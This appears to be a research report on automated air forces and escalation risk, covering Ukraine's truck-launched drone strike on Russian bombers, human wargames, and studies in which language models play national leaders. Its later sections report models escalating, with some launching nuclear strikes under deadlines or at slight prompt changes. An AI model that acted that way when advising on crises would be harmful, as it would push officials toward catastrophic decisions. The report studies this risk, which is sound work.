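Russia had few other places to base its bombers. It has about a hundred military airfields, but only about a quarter have the 3,000-metre runway that a heavy bomber needs, and only four were suitable as permanent bases. Commanders had moved the bombers farther from Ukraine to protect them from long-range drones, but this did not protect them from drones brought in by truck.

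Russia had also talked about shelters since 2022 without building any. Starchak gives four reasons:

- Planners assumed nobody would attack nuclear bombers, for fear of a nuclear response.
- Officers worried that hangars would slow down a take-off in an emergency.
- Bombers could then use only the airfields that had hangars.
- The defence industry was slow to start making anything new.

Days before the attack, officials showed the defence minister a model of a proposed shelter, a half-open fabric hangar that would not have stopped a drone.

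A solid shelter probably would have protected the bombers. Tochnyi, a group that analyses open-source imagery, found that a drone had hit an earth-covered shelter at Belaya and left only superficial burn marks. This is a single case, but it is what one would expect from a 1.6-kilogram warhead. Such a shelter protects well against many cheap drones, although a heavy missile could still break it open. Bombers are much larger than fighters, so their shelters would cost far more.

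Russia has moved its bombers again since the attack. Kristensen and colleagues find from satellite images that most Tu-95s are now at Ukrainka, in the Far East, with only one or two at each of the other three bases. The larger Tu-160s are more scattered. Ukrainka is in the Amur region, where Russia reported an attack on 1 June, and a second truck that reached the base could threaten most of the Tu-95s at once. Russia seems to have judged the bombers safer at one remote, well-guarded base than spread across several it cannot guard well.

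Keeping bombers ready to take off would help little, because drones launched from five kilometres away and flying at 40 metres per second would arrive in about two minutes. Keeping some bombers in the air at all times would protect those bombers, but Starchak points out that constant patrols wear out both aircraft and crews.

### A nuclear power's restraint

Russia's published nuclear policy, revised in 2024, lists the conditions under which it might use nuclear weapons. One is an attack on important military sites whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. Dahlgren and MacKenzie think the strike met that condition. Another concerns a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. That condition did not apply because the drones took off inside Russia.

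Russia did not use nuclear weapons or, as far as the public could tell, change the readiness of its nuclear forces. Its deputy foreign minister urged Washington and London to prevent further escalation, and President Vladimir Putin told President Trump that he would respond. Russia responded with a conventional attack on Kyiv using 400 drones and 40 missiles, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026).

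One explanation is that Russia can do without its bombers in a nuclear war. Hoffmann points out that Russia relies on submarines and mobile missiles to strike back after an attack, and that bombers make up only about a tenth of its strategic launchers. The Polish research institute PISM also concluded that the strike had not undermined Russia's ability to retaliate. Starchak adds that the bombers had fired conventional missiles for years, first at Syria and then at Ukraine, and so had in practice become ordinary military targets.

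Mark Massa of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, argues more broadly that analysts exaggerate the risk that conventional attacks on nuclear forces will lead to nuclear war, though he accepts that a state about to lose a large part of its arsenal might use it. The Foreign Affairs essay goes further and argues that the threat of nuclear retaliation no longer protects even nuclear forces from conventional attack. It recommends that states defend their bases better and pledge not to strike each other's nuclear sites.

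These conclusions rest on one attack by a state without nuclear weapons, more than three years into a war. Russian leaders did not have to wonder whether the drones were the start of a nuclear strike, as they would have if the United States or China had destroyed the same eleven bombers during a crisis. Dahlgren and MacKenzie note that Russia has responded more strongly when it suspected Western involvement. After Ukraine used Western missiles against targets in Russia in November 2024, Russia fired a nuclear-capable missile at Ukraine.

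The type of target also matters. Hoffmann thinks destroying a missile submarine in port would cross a much more serious threshold, because Russia counts on those submarines to survive a first strike. They are exposed in port, and Starchak names them among the likely targets of a similar operation.

Massa also suggests that drones might help the United States threaten an opponent's nuclear forces as China's arsenal grows. By Schelling's reasoning, this could make a crisis more dangerous, because a government that feared losing its nuclear weapons to hidden drones would have a stronger reason to use or disperse them early.

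### Weapons hidden before a crisis

Spiderweb meets some parts of the test of lead, concealment and payoff better than others. Ukraine hid its preparations almost perfectly, and the drones destroyed aircraft worth thousands of times their cost. But the attack did not prepare the way for a ground advance, and Russia was still able to retaliate within days. Ukraine also faced none of the usual political consequences of striking first, because Russia had started the war.

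A state planning to start a war could follow such a strike with bombers and missiles of its own. Israel did something similar later in June 2025, when it opened its attack on Iran with the help of drones its agents had hidden there. CSIS's *Ungentlemanly Robots* connects the two operations and recommends that American special forces develop standard methods for planting autonomous sensors and weapons that can guide long-range strikes. A state using such weapons could destroy an air force on the ground without first bringing its own aircraft within range, as Israel had to do in 1967.

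Hidden weapons also create a pressure to attack early that ordinary forces do not. Weaver writes that a small drone can lie switched off for days or weeks within ten kilometres of its target, and the Ukrainian cabins could keep theirs charged for longer. But a guard who searches a truck or an agent who talks may expose them. A government with drones hidden near a rival's bases would lose them if the rival found them, so it might attack as soon as searches began, even if it would otherwise have waited.

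The rival's position would be just as difficult. After Spiderweb, Russian truck inspections caused large traffic jams, Weaver reports, yet Russian ports alone handle the equivalent of more than six million standard containers a year. If inspectors found one truck full of drones during a crisis, their government would not know how many others there were or how soon the drones would launch. Solid shelters would reduce that danger even if inspectors missed the trucks.

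## Wargames with human players and automated forces

No two states with large autonomous air forces have yet faced each other in a crisis, so researchers use wargames to study how their leaders might behave in one. In a wargame, people play commanders or ministers, receive a scenario and decide what to do as events unfold. Armed forces also use wargames to train officers.

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that a wargame is as valuable for showing how and why players decide as for showing what they decide. Experts bring habits and a sense of risk to the game that they might never mention in an interview, and the discussion afterwards lets them explain their reasoning.

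Games are much weaker evidence of how often something would happen. Most researchers can run only a few games, and the designers write the scenario. If their script includes a weapon misfire, the game shows how people respond to a misfire but not how likely one is. Lin-Greenberg (2022) adds in *Wargame of Drones* that players may take more risks than they would in a real crisis, because nobody gets hurt and time is short.

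Secrecy also limits these wargames. The player briefing for the Hoover Institution's *U.S.-PRC Crisis Simulation* (2023) forbids discussion of real plans or classified material, so an officer who knows how a real force would behave may have to keep quiet about it.

### RAND's game in East Asia

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and eight colleagues, describes a single wargame about a future conflict in East Asia. China faced the United States and allies such as Japan and South Korea, and both sides had many autonomous systems. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese foundation, gives this account of the moves:

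1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from Laoshi, China's central AI system for supporting decisions. The carrier was not modern enough for this to matter much.
2. The United States and Japan held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers and China claims. They set their ships' missile defences to work without human approval. China only watched.
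3. On its AI's instructions, China sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
4. China began unrestricted submarine operations to keep Japanese civilian ships in port, and an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank.
5. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines. China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, and they sank a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths.
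6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew out of range and China declared victory.

The game ended there, but the American side said it would next have considered attacking China's aircraft carriers.

The Americans and Japanese mostly kept a human "in the loop", meaning that a person made the final decision, and sent machines into danger. China left many decisions to AI but had more people on the front line because its forces were less modern. RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when people make the decisions and machines are at risk, and much more likely when machines make the decisions and people are at risk.

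China may have thought that attacking uncrewed ships and aircraft was safe because nobody would die, but its opponents responded by attacking the submarine, which had a crew. When only one side has replaced its people with machines, a fight that starts with machines can quickly kill people on the other side.

The more cautious approach also left the Americans and Japanese reacting for most of the game, while China chose when to escalate. A government that saw this result might conclude that it should leave more decisions to machines, even though RAND considers that the more dangerous choice.

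### Speed, signals and de-escalation

RAND reports that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation puts more weight on the fact that the Americans could not understand the purpose of the Chinese AI's actions, and that people feel little reluctance to attack an uncrewed ship or aircraft. None of the six moves clearly depended on a machine acting before a person could stop it. The game is therefore better evidence for the danger of machines whose actions people can't understand than for the danger of machine speed.

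RAND found that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, presumably because a government that risks lives looks more determined. Yet players did not necessarily see a switch from crewed to uncrewed systems as a weaker commitment to an ally. This is some evidence against Leys's concern that South Korea would trust American robots less than American troops.

Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy they gave their machines. This works only if the opponent knows about the change. A warship with its missile defences on automatic looks the same as one whose crew must approve each shot, so a government would have to announce the setting and convince its opponent.

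RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. It lists this as an implication for deterrence, not a finding of the game, but the game's final move illustrates the problem. The withdrawing fleets could have been backing down or moving to safety before a new attack, which the American players were in fact considering. People could easily misread such a move too, though they might telephone the other side to ask what it meant.

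RAND ran only one game, which was enough to show that such a chain of events is possible and how players justified each step, but not to estimate how likely the chain is. One escalation in one game is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3 to 100 percent. No one played the same scenario with crewed forces, so the game cannot show that automation caused the escalation. RAND called the report exploratory and recommended more games.

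### Losing a drone or losing a crew

Lin-Greenberg, a political scientist at MIT, made that kind of comparison by running two versions of the same crisis. In his scenario, a fictional state called Katunia shoots down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, an American ally, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. The versions differed only in what teams learned about the aircraft. Four teams learned that it was a remotely piloted MQ-1 Predator drone, and three learned that it was an MC-12 whose crew of four had died.

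The 28 players all had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or drone operations. Lin-Greenberg assigned them at random to teams of three to five, and each team had 30 minutes to write a response plan for a senior commander. Nobody played Katunia, so Lin-Greenberg did not have to judge who had won each exchange, but the players also faced no opponent who could retaliate.

| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crew lost (3 teams) |
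|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Planned a recovery mission into Katunia | 1, if easy | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would cause unwanted escalation | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |

The result is unlikely to be a coincidence, even though there were only seven games. If the type of aircraft had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 35 chance, or about 3 percent, that the three teams recommending strikes were exactly the three that had lost a crew.

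Lin-Greenberg gives two reasons why losing a drone led to less escalation. First, teams that had lost a drone saw little need to destroy Katunia's missiles to prevent more such losses, and they feared that a strike would start something worse. One officer's team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." Second, losing a drone provoked less anger. Players joked about it, with one suggesting that they send Katunia a bill, whereas a colonel whose team had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." Both reasons came up in the discussions, but the teams talked mostly about future losses and escalation.

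The teams that lost a drone still planned to respond. One planned a show of force near the border, and a second wanted to fly another reconnaissance mission to show resolve. A third planned to have fighters escort future drones and threatened to strike if Katunia fired again. Those escorts would put pilots back in danger, so the next aircraft Katunia shot down might be crewed.

To check the result on a larger group, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers about a similar incident. They chose one of five responses, ranging from no action to an airstrike on the missile site. On average they chose milder responses to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot was rescued, so deaths do not explain the whole difference.

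In 2015, Russia behaved much like his players. When Turkey shot down a Russian drone that October, Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

### Does restraint invite more attacks?

Lin-Greenberg found in another of his wargames that if governments respond mildly to the loss of a drone, their rivals may shoot down more of them. Boston University's *The Remote Revolution*, an account of a talk about his later book, reports his conclusion that drones make conflicts more frequent but generally less intense. Leys reached much the same view by working through imagined crises.

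The total risk depends on how much more frequent the incidents become. Suppose the loss of a crewed aircraft leads to military strikes half the time and the loss of a drone one time in ten. Using drones would then make strikes more common only if rivals shot down more than five times as many drones as they would have crewed aircraft.

An essay in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, argues that automated systems make escalation more likely because leaders take bigger risks with them. For example, in February 2018 Iran sent an armed drone from Syria into Israeli airspace. According to the essay, Iran would not have sent a crewed aircraft. Israel shot down the drone and struck the base it had come from. Syrian missiles then brought down an Israeli F-16, and Israel attacked Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus before Russia stepped in to calm things down.

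This case supports both sides. The drone may well have made Iran bolder, as the essay says, but the fighting became much more serious after Israel lost a crewed jet. Israel was also responding to an intrusion by an armed drone, whereas Lin-Greenberg tested how a government responds to losing one of its own drones.

The Forge and Lin-Greenberg also both cite Iran's destruction of a large, $130 million American surveillance drone in 2019. The Forge stresses that President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, while Lin-Greenberg stresses that the United States settled for a cyberattack. Trump cancelled the strike less than an hour before it was due. He said it would have made a big difference if someone had been in the drone.

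Lin-Greenberg accepts that restraint has limits. A state that lost too many drones to carry out its missions might respond as forcefully as it would to the loss of a crew, and a state with a small fleet would reach that point sooner. Fast replacement would delay that point, because an air force that can replace ten lost drones within a month has less reason to escalate than one that must wait three years.

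His results provide little evidence about a first strike on an air base, because his players lost one unarmed drone in flight. An attack on parked aircraft would probably also kill mechanics, guards and others on the base, even if all the aircraft were uncrewed. The victim would then be in a similar position to the teams that had lost a crew, all of which recommended strikes.

### When a rival's AI is a mystery

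CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* examined whether players act differently when they do not know how much a rival relies on AI. In two exercises in early 2023, 29 players with at least ten years of national security experience represented Green, a nuclear-armed state whose ally Orange was in a dispute with Purple, Green's nuclear-armed rival. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it.

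Purple followed a script, unknown to the players, that escalated in each of three rounds. The first round was a crisis without fighting. In the second, Purple fired cruise missiles at an airfield and a naval base in Orange, killing four of Green's military advisers. In the third, it launched large conventional strikes that destroyed a tenth of Green's air and naval forces.

CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in their overall strategy, the forcefulness of their first responses, the parts of Purple's military network they attacked, or the risk of nuclear war they perceived. The only significant difference came in the third round, when the players who did not know Purple's capabilities struck back harder. CSIS concluded that AI is not inherently escalatory.

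With so few players, a real difference could easily go undetected. If each group had 14 players, and 7 in one and 11 in the other chose a military response, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about a quarter of the time, so it would not be statistically significant. The positive result is also uncertain. CSIS made at least six comparisons, and if each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 26 percent. CSIS says it needs more players, including more from outside the United States.

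If the third-round result is real, hiding a capability can make a rival strike harder once fighting begins, because the rival fears the worst. A state might, for example, conceal how ready its aircraft are in order to gain a lead. The players who struck harder said they wanted to "escalate to de-escalate", meaning they hoped a heavy blow would end the fighting.

Players in the uninformed group wanted to send more reconnaissance aircraft and sensors to find out what Purple's AI was doing. Some worried that Purple would notice and move its own forces forward to avoid seeming to fall behind, but most thought the information was worth the risk. Each side in July 1914 reasoned in much the same way about its preliminary military measures.

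### Weapons that misfire

The largest of these games tested whether the quality of an AI weapon affects how people use it. In *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 48 teams, with 214 national security experts in all, each advised the US president in a fictional crisis set in 2026. Small Chinese militia boats had gathered near an American aircraft carrier and its escorts close to the Taiwan Strait, and the Americans had a new AI weapon that could defend the ships. The researchers also had AI models play the game, but the human results don't depend on the models' results.

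Each team learned whether the weapon's accuracy was high or low and whether its crew was well or poorly trained, then recommended rules for using it. In the next move, the president used the weapon regardless of the team's advice, and it misfired and killed Chinese militiamen. The team then had to respond to China, which wanted either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

Neither accuracy nor training had a measurable effect on what the teams recommended, but China's attitude did. This suggests that people in a crisis care more about what a rival wants than about technical details. But the researchers set China's attitude for each team, whereas a real government has to guess its rival's attitude.

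In *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, Keating (2026) describes a similar game he joined in autumn 2025 at the Hoover Institution, a Stanford University research institute. He played one of China's top military leaders. His team could switch on an AI system to coordinate the defences of every Chinese ship in the region. The system had reached 95 percent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. The team switched it on but required a person to approve each shot. In the game's script, the system malfunctioned anyway and killed Americans.

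Every group in that game kept a human in the loop, however dangerous the crisis became. Their caution was reasonable, because if a system makes an independent error in one of every 20 decisions, the chance of at least one error passes 50 percent after 14 decisions. But the players risked no real ships by firing too late, and armies at war are not always as cautious, as the Russian drone attack on Zaporizhzhia showed.

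Two more games had narrower aims. The Atlantic Council's *Aquatic Tiger* (2026) explored what long-range underwater drones could do in a conflict over Taiwan. In the National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026), people played NATO members against a Russian side run by AI, so the game automated the opponent's decisions rather than its forces.

### Three different effects of automation

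Arguments about automated forces often conflate three effects. Machines can speed up engagements, leaving people less time to stop a mistake. They can lower the human stakes by putting fewer people in danger. They can also speed up force generation.

| Effect | When it matters | Human-player games that bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Faster engagements | Seconds to hours, once forces meet | RAND, Lamparth and colleagues, Keating |
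| Lower human stakes | When a government sends forces, and after it loses some | Lin-Greenberg, RAND |
| Faster force generation | Days to years, mostly before fighting starts | None directly |

A weapon can have one effect without the others. A Predator lowers the human stakes but fights no faster, because a person flies it. A warship's automatic missile defences react in seconds, but fighting still puts its crew at risk. The American CCAs at Beale should be ready to leave at any moment, but they may fight no faster than crewed aircraft if a fighter pilot directs them in battle.

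The effects can also work against each other. Governments seem to respond more mildly to a loss when fewer lives are at stake, which gives them time to negotiate, but faster engagements and faster force generation both reduce that time. A study that finds drones calming, like Lin-Greenberg's, is therefore not evidence that fast force generation is safe, and a game that goes wrong because software misfires is not evidence that it is dangerous.

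Two tactical games show how low stakes can change behaviour before any loss leads to a crisis. In *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020), American and Russian sides fought small ground battles in a baseline game and a game with AI. The researchers adapted the rules of a commercial wargame to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles. Players often used these robotic vehicles openly as bait. Doing the same near a tense border would give the other side something to shoot at, a risk a cautious commander would avoid with a crewed vehicle.

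### No game has tested faster force generation

No published wargame with human players appears to have tested directly whether faster force generation makes people more likely to strike first. In the games above, the forces were largely in place when play began, and the researchers did not vary how many days a side needed to ready its aircraft or how quickly it could replace its losses. Governments may have run such games in secret.

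The closest published example is a simulated conflict between China and the US-Japan alliance in the Department of Defense's *Regional Net Assessment* (2014). Each side misjudged how the other would respond to its deployments of force. China deliberately avoided hitting American forces, not realizing that its other attacks were already enough to bring the United States into the war. The United States then struck the Chinese mainland, which crossed China's threshold for escalating.

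The simulation also suggests that ready forces do not always lead to a fast response. The United States and Japan acted more slowly than China because they had to reconcile their different aims first. Automated aircraft would not have shortened that process, and might have made the delay more harmful if China's forces had been ready to exploit it.

Researchers could test this directly using Lin-Greenberg's method. Two teams would face each other in the same crisis, and the researchers would randomly set a full build-up to take either two days or fifteen. They would record whether either team attacked or mobilized first, and how early. Further versions could vary how soon each side noticed the other's preparations and how well its aircraft could survive an attack, which would cover lead, concealment and payoff.

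Such a test would need many players. Suppose teams struck first in 20 percent of the slow games and 50 percent of the fast ones. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting even that large a difference, researchers would need about 40 games of each kind. With two teams of four in each game, that is 640 players, three times as many as Lamparth and colleagues recruited. Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas report in *AI GONE AWRY Game* that sessions of what appears to be the same game ran from August 2023 to November 2024.

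Researchers could halve the number of players by scripting the opponent, as CSIS did, but they would lose the most important interaction between the two sides. In Schelling's account, each side becomes more dangerous because it sees that the other is afraid. A scripted opponent will attack on the same day no matter how frightened or threatening the players become.

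## Wargames with AI models as players

Properly testing whether fast force generation leads people to strike first would need hundreds of expert players. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can complete hundreds of games in a few hours, and researchers have been using them to play presidents and generals in simulated crises.

These studies bear only indirectly on automated air forces, because they concern automating the decision to use force, and a government could automate either the decision or the aircraft without the other. The two become linked if forces can be made ready so fast that staff officers have no time to work out options. Against a rival with a two-day build-up, a government might have about ten hours to respond before falling badly behind, and its staff could be tempted to ask a model what to do. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation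 in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, imagine an officer at US European Command giving a model data on Russian troop movements and asking for ways to deter an attack. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said humans will keep control of nuclear use. Even so, models may influence which options those humans see.

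### Eight nations, fourteen days

Much of the later work builds on *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each of its games, one model played eight fictional nations with conflicting aims. The games lasted 14 turns, each representing a day, and opened with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack. Every turn, the nations chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and a second model described the consequences. Each of five models played each opening ten times, for a total of 150 games.

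The researchers scored every action: −2 for de-escalation, 0 for maintaining the status quo, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack. All five models escalated at the start, and none de-escalated significantly over the following days. Military capacity rose with every model and in every starting scenario. In some games the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, with no predictable pattern.

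The table gives averages per game for the opening without a conflict.

| Model | Violent actions | Nuclear attacks | Escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0 | 9.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.4 | 1.2 | 20.9 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 6.0 | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 16.3 | 20.4 | 19.1 |

GPT-4 scored twice as high for escalation as Llama-2-Chat without taking any violent action, because it took roughly three times as many actions and the small ones added up. GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training to follow instructions and avoid harm, ordered 17 times as many nuclear attacks as GPT-3.5 but scored slightly lower than it. A high score can therefore mean that a model starts wars or that it takes many minor actions, although constant posturing might also alarm a wary neighbouring state.

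Some of the models' written reasons resembled those of governments in 1914. When a nation called Purple acquired nuclear weapons, GPT-3.5, playing Red, ordered a full nuclear attack "to neutralize their nuclear threat". In a human government, this would be called a preventive motive.

Elbaum and Panter reran the scenario that opens without a conflict, using one small model and ten games for each setting. Adding fewer than 50 words that told the model to think about de-escalation before acting cut the average escalation score by 57 percent. Making its output less random cut the score by 48 percent. They conclude that calls to keep such models out of national security work are premature. But the score still rose over the 14 days, even with the added instruction, and a similarly short instruction could presumably make a model escalate more.

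### Models and experts in the same crisis

Lamparth and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and human experts play their Taiwan Strait wargame. Each model wrote the discussion of a six-person team and then the team's decisions, in 80 games per set-up. The models chose some of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did: 16 for GPT-3.5, 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

Two of the actions concerned force generation. After the American weapon misfired and killed Chinese militiamen, all three models chose to surge defence production more often than the experts did. GPT-3.5 was also more likely to call up reserves or start a draft. Yet before the misfire, the models were more likely than the experts to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon. Being readier to mobilize but no readier to shoot first is safe only if the opponent does not mistake mobilization for the start of an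 attack. The game could not test whether China would make that mistake, because the researchers had set its attitude in advance.

The models were poor substitutes for people in other ways. The simulated players rarely disagreed, and describing all of them as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference to their choices. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included the president's priorities, even though one of them was to avoid escalating the crisis. This may be because protecting American lives came first on the list. These models were from 2023 and 2024, and later ones may play human roles better, but that would have to be checked before using them to replace 640 expert players.

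### Deadlines and the chance to strike first

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) put newer models under time pressure. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced an intention, which could be a lie. Nine games could run for up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns.

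Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play more than that of the other models. Against rival models, it lost all four of its open-ended games but won six of eight games with a deadline. If deadlines had made no difference, all six wins would have fallen in those eight games by chance only about 3 percent of the time. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. While losing on the last turn of a contest over minerals, it wrote that "there is no future turn to recover" and launched a nuclear strike. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne accepts that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

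*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) supports the same conclusion. Four models played 320 games, 80 under each of four sets of rules. War broke out in 65 percent of the ordinary games and in all 80 games in which the models knew there would be exactly ten rounds. Nobody can punish an attack in the last round, so each side has a reason to attack then, and therefore in the round before. Letting the models communicate cut the share of games that led to war to 42.5 percent.

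A temporary lead in readiness creates this kind of deadline, because the lead disappears once the rival catches up. These results suggest that a model advising a government with such a lead would be more likely to recommend an attack than its behaviour in an open-ended test indicates.

One of Payne's scenarios also comes close to Schelling's fear of surprise attack. The briefing warned that the opponent might launch within hours, that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate, and that failing to act first meant certain destruction. The three models responded very differently:

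- Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn because "the window for preemptive action is closing". No other model deliberately chose all-out war in any of the 21 games.
- GPT-5.2 de-escalated when Payne did not enforce the deadline. When he did, it went as far as a final nuclear warning, which the game's random accidents then turned into all-out war.
- Claude first returned its forces to their starting positions, noting that the intelligence had significant gaps. It then escalated gradually and won.

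Claude's doubts were justified, because no enemy launch was programmed to follow the countdown in the briefing. Gemini acted on a first-move advantage that the briefing had greatly exaggerated, as Van Evera thinks governments often do. But the twelve games with deadlines were spread over four scenarios, so only about three were of this kind, too few to estimate how often any of the models would launch.

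Payne also reports a modest first-mover advantage, because the side he named as the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models. If the sides were evenly matched, the aggressor would win at least ten games about 41 percent of the time by chance. The aggressor also did not move first, since both sides always chose simultaneously.

Mobilization hardly features in these games. Payne's list includes general mobilization only as part of all-out conventional war, the last step before the nuclear options. His models could not call up their forces and wait, as Russia and Austria-Hungary did in 1912–13, so the games cannot show whether a call-up would have provoked an attack.

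### How often models choose nuclear weapons

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of Payne's games. No model ever chose any of the eight options for giving ground, even when losing. Jensen and colleagues found less escalation in a much larger test, which asked eight models to advise real states in 151 scenarios written by experts and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 crisis scenarios, the models chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers and to threaten their use in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

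The two results are closer than they look, because a game contains many decisions. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions counting both sides. If each decision carried a 2 percent chance of nuclear use, about 47 percent of games would include it at least once. That is half the rate Payne found, so something else in his games must have made nuclear use more likely.

Jensen and colleagues also asked each model every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the crisis questions, and for 24 percent a model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer with ten hours to respond might ask only once and not learn that asking again would have produced different advice.

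### Why do the models escalate?

Rivera and colleagues suggested that the cause might be the models' training text, since scholars of international relations write more about how states escalate than about how they back down. Panda and Reddie make a similar argument. The difference between GPT-4 and GPT-4-Base fits this account, with later training holding back tendencies learned from text. Payne thinks such training also explains GPT-5.2's restraint in open-ended games, and that a deadline can overcome that restraint, though he concedes that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces models' geopolitical bias to the later training rather than to the original text.

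Training cannot be the whole explanation, because the same model behaves differently when the wording changes. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed state facing an opponent that could not retaliate. In the version where the state was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of 30 runs. With the crisis unchanged, the rate was 93 percent when the English prompt also told the model to do all its reasoning in English, and 37 percent when it told the model to reason in Japanese.

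Wording affects more recent models too. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) describes a game about a dispute over Greenland in which text that drew attention to coercion made all eight models escalate more, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7. Mistral Large 3 escalated in 21 percent of rounds, up from 5 percent, although the study counts economic pressure and harsh rhetoric as escalation. Wording mattered less in the test by Jensen and colleagues, where sentences about national survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share of nuclear answers by at most 8 percentage points. The country being advised made a bigger difference, with a share of 10 percent for the United States and 31 percent for North Korea.

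A game's rules may matter as much as its wording. In Payne's game, the side that escalated further on a given turn gained territory, and territory decided the winner, so a model that played to win had good reason to escalate and none to make concessions. Touchent designed his scenario so that launching always won, and his prompt told the model that its leaders expected it to win. In *Age of LLM* (2026), a two-player strategy game, the prompt named nuclear and military victory as the ways to win and mentioned peace only as a way to force a draw. The paper acknowledges that this plausibly skewed the results. But the rules do not fully determine how a model plays, since GPT-5.2 mostly held back in Payne's open-ended games, which used the same scoring.

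League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, argue that nobody yet knows which explanation is right. The two analysts, from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had models play Red and Blue, two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute. In the first version, the players set their own aims, and the crisis ended without war, though with some nuclear demonstrations. In the second, Red received new tactical nuclear weapons that gave it a slight advantage, and the crisis again ended without war, this time with no demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players used nuclear weapons.

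League and Dawson take this as a hint that models escalate because of the goals a game sets. If so, an order to win led Red to attack and a stronger force alone did not, which would be mildly reassuring about faster force generation. But they ran each version only a few times, and their game also differed from Payne's by letting players write their own moves instead of choosing from a list. They admit they cannot tell which difference mattered.

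The researchers propose playing one scenario a few hundred times with a fixed version of one model, varying whether the players receive a goal and whether they choose moves from a list. They warn that running one model more often measures its bias more precisely but does not remove it, so they would then need to run games with other models and human players.

The same experiment could also set the build-up time at either two or fifteen days, which none of these studies has varied. The crisis would need to be unlike any in the history books, since a model given one that resembled July 1914 might mobilize simply because Russia did in 1914. In a set of Napoleonic wargames that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game.

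## The Taiwan Strait: massed drones and warning time

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island about 170 kilometres off its coast, and is prepared to take it by force. In such a war, aircraft would need little preparation to cross the strait, while ships would need a great deal. The crossing would take about 11 minutes for a jet flying at 900 kilometres per hour and nearly six hours for a ship sailing at 30 kilometres per hour. China could therefore bombard Taiwan almost without notice, but to occupy the island it would have to send most of its invasion force by sea.

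### American drones to buy time

Admiral Samuel Paparo, commander of US forces in the Pacific, has said he wants to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" if China invades Taiwan. In *Hellscape for Taiwan*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Pettyjohn and Campbell (2026) explain that his uncrewed systems would attack the invasion fleet first and "buy time" for other forces to arrive. *Crossing a Hellscape* (Easton, 2026) traces the term to August 2023, the month the Pentagon announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of expendable uncrewed systems quickly.

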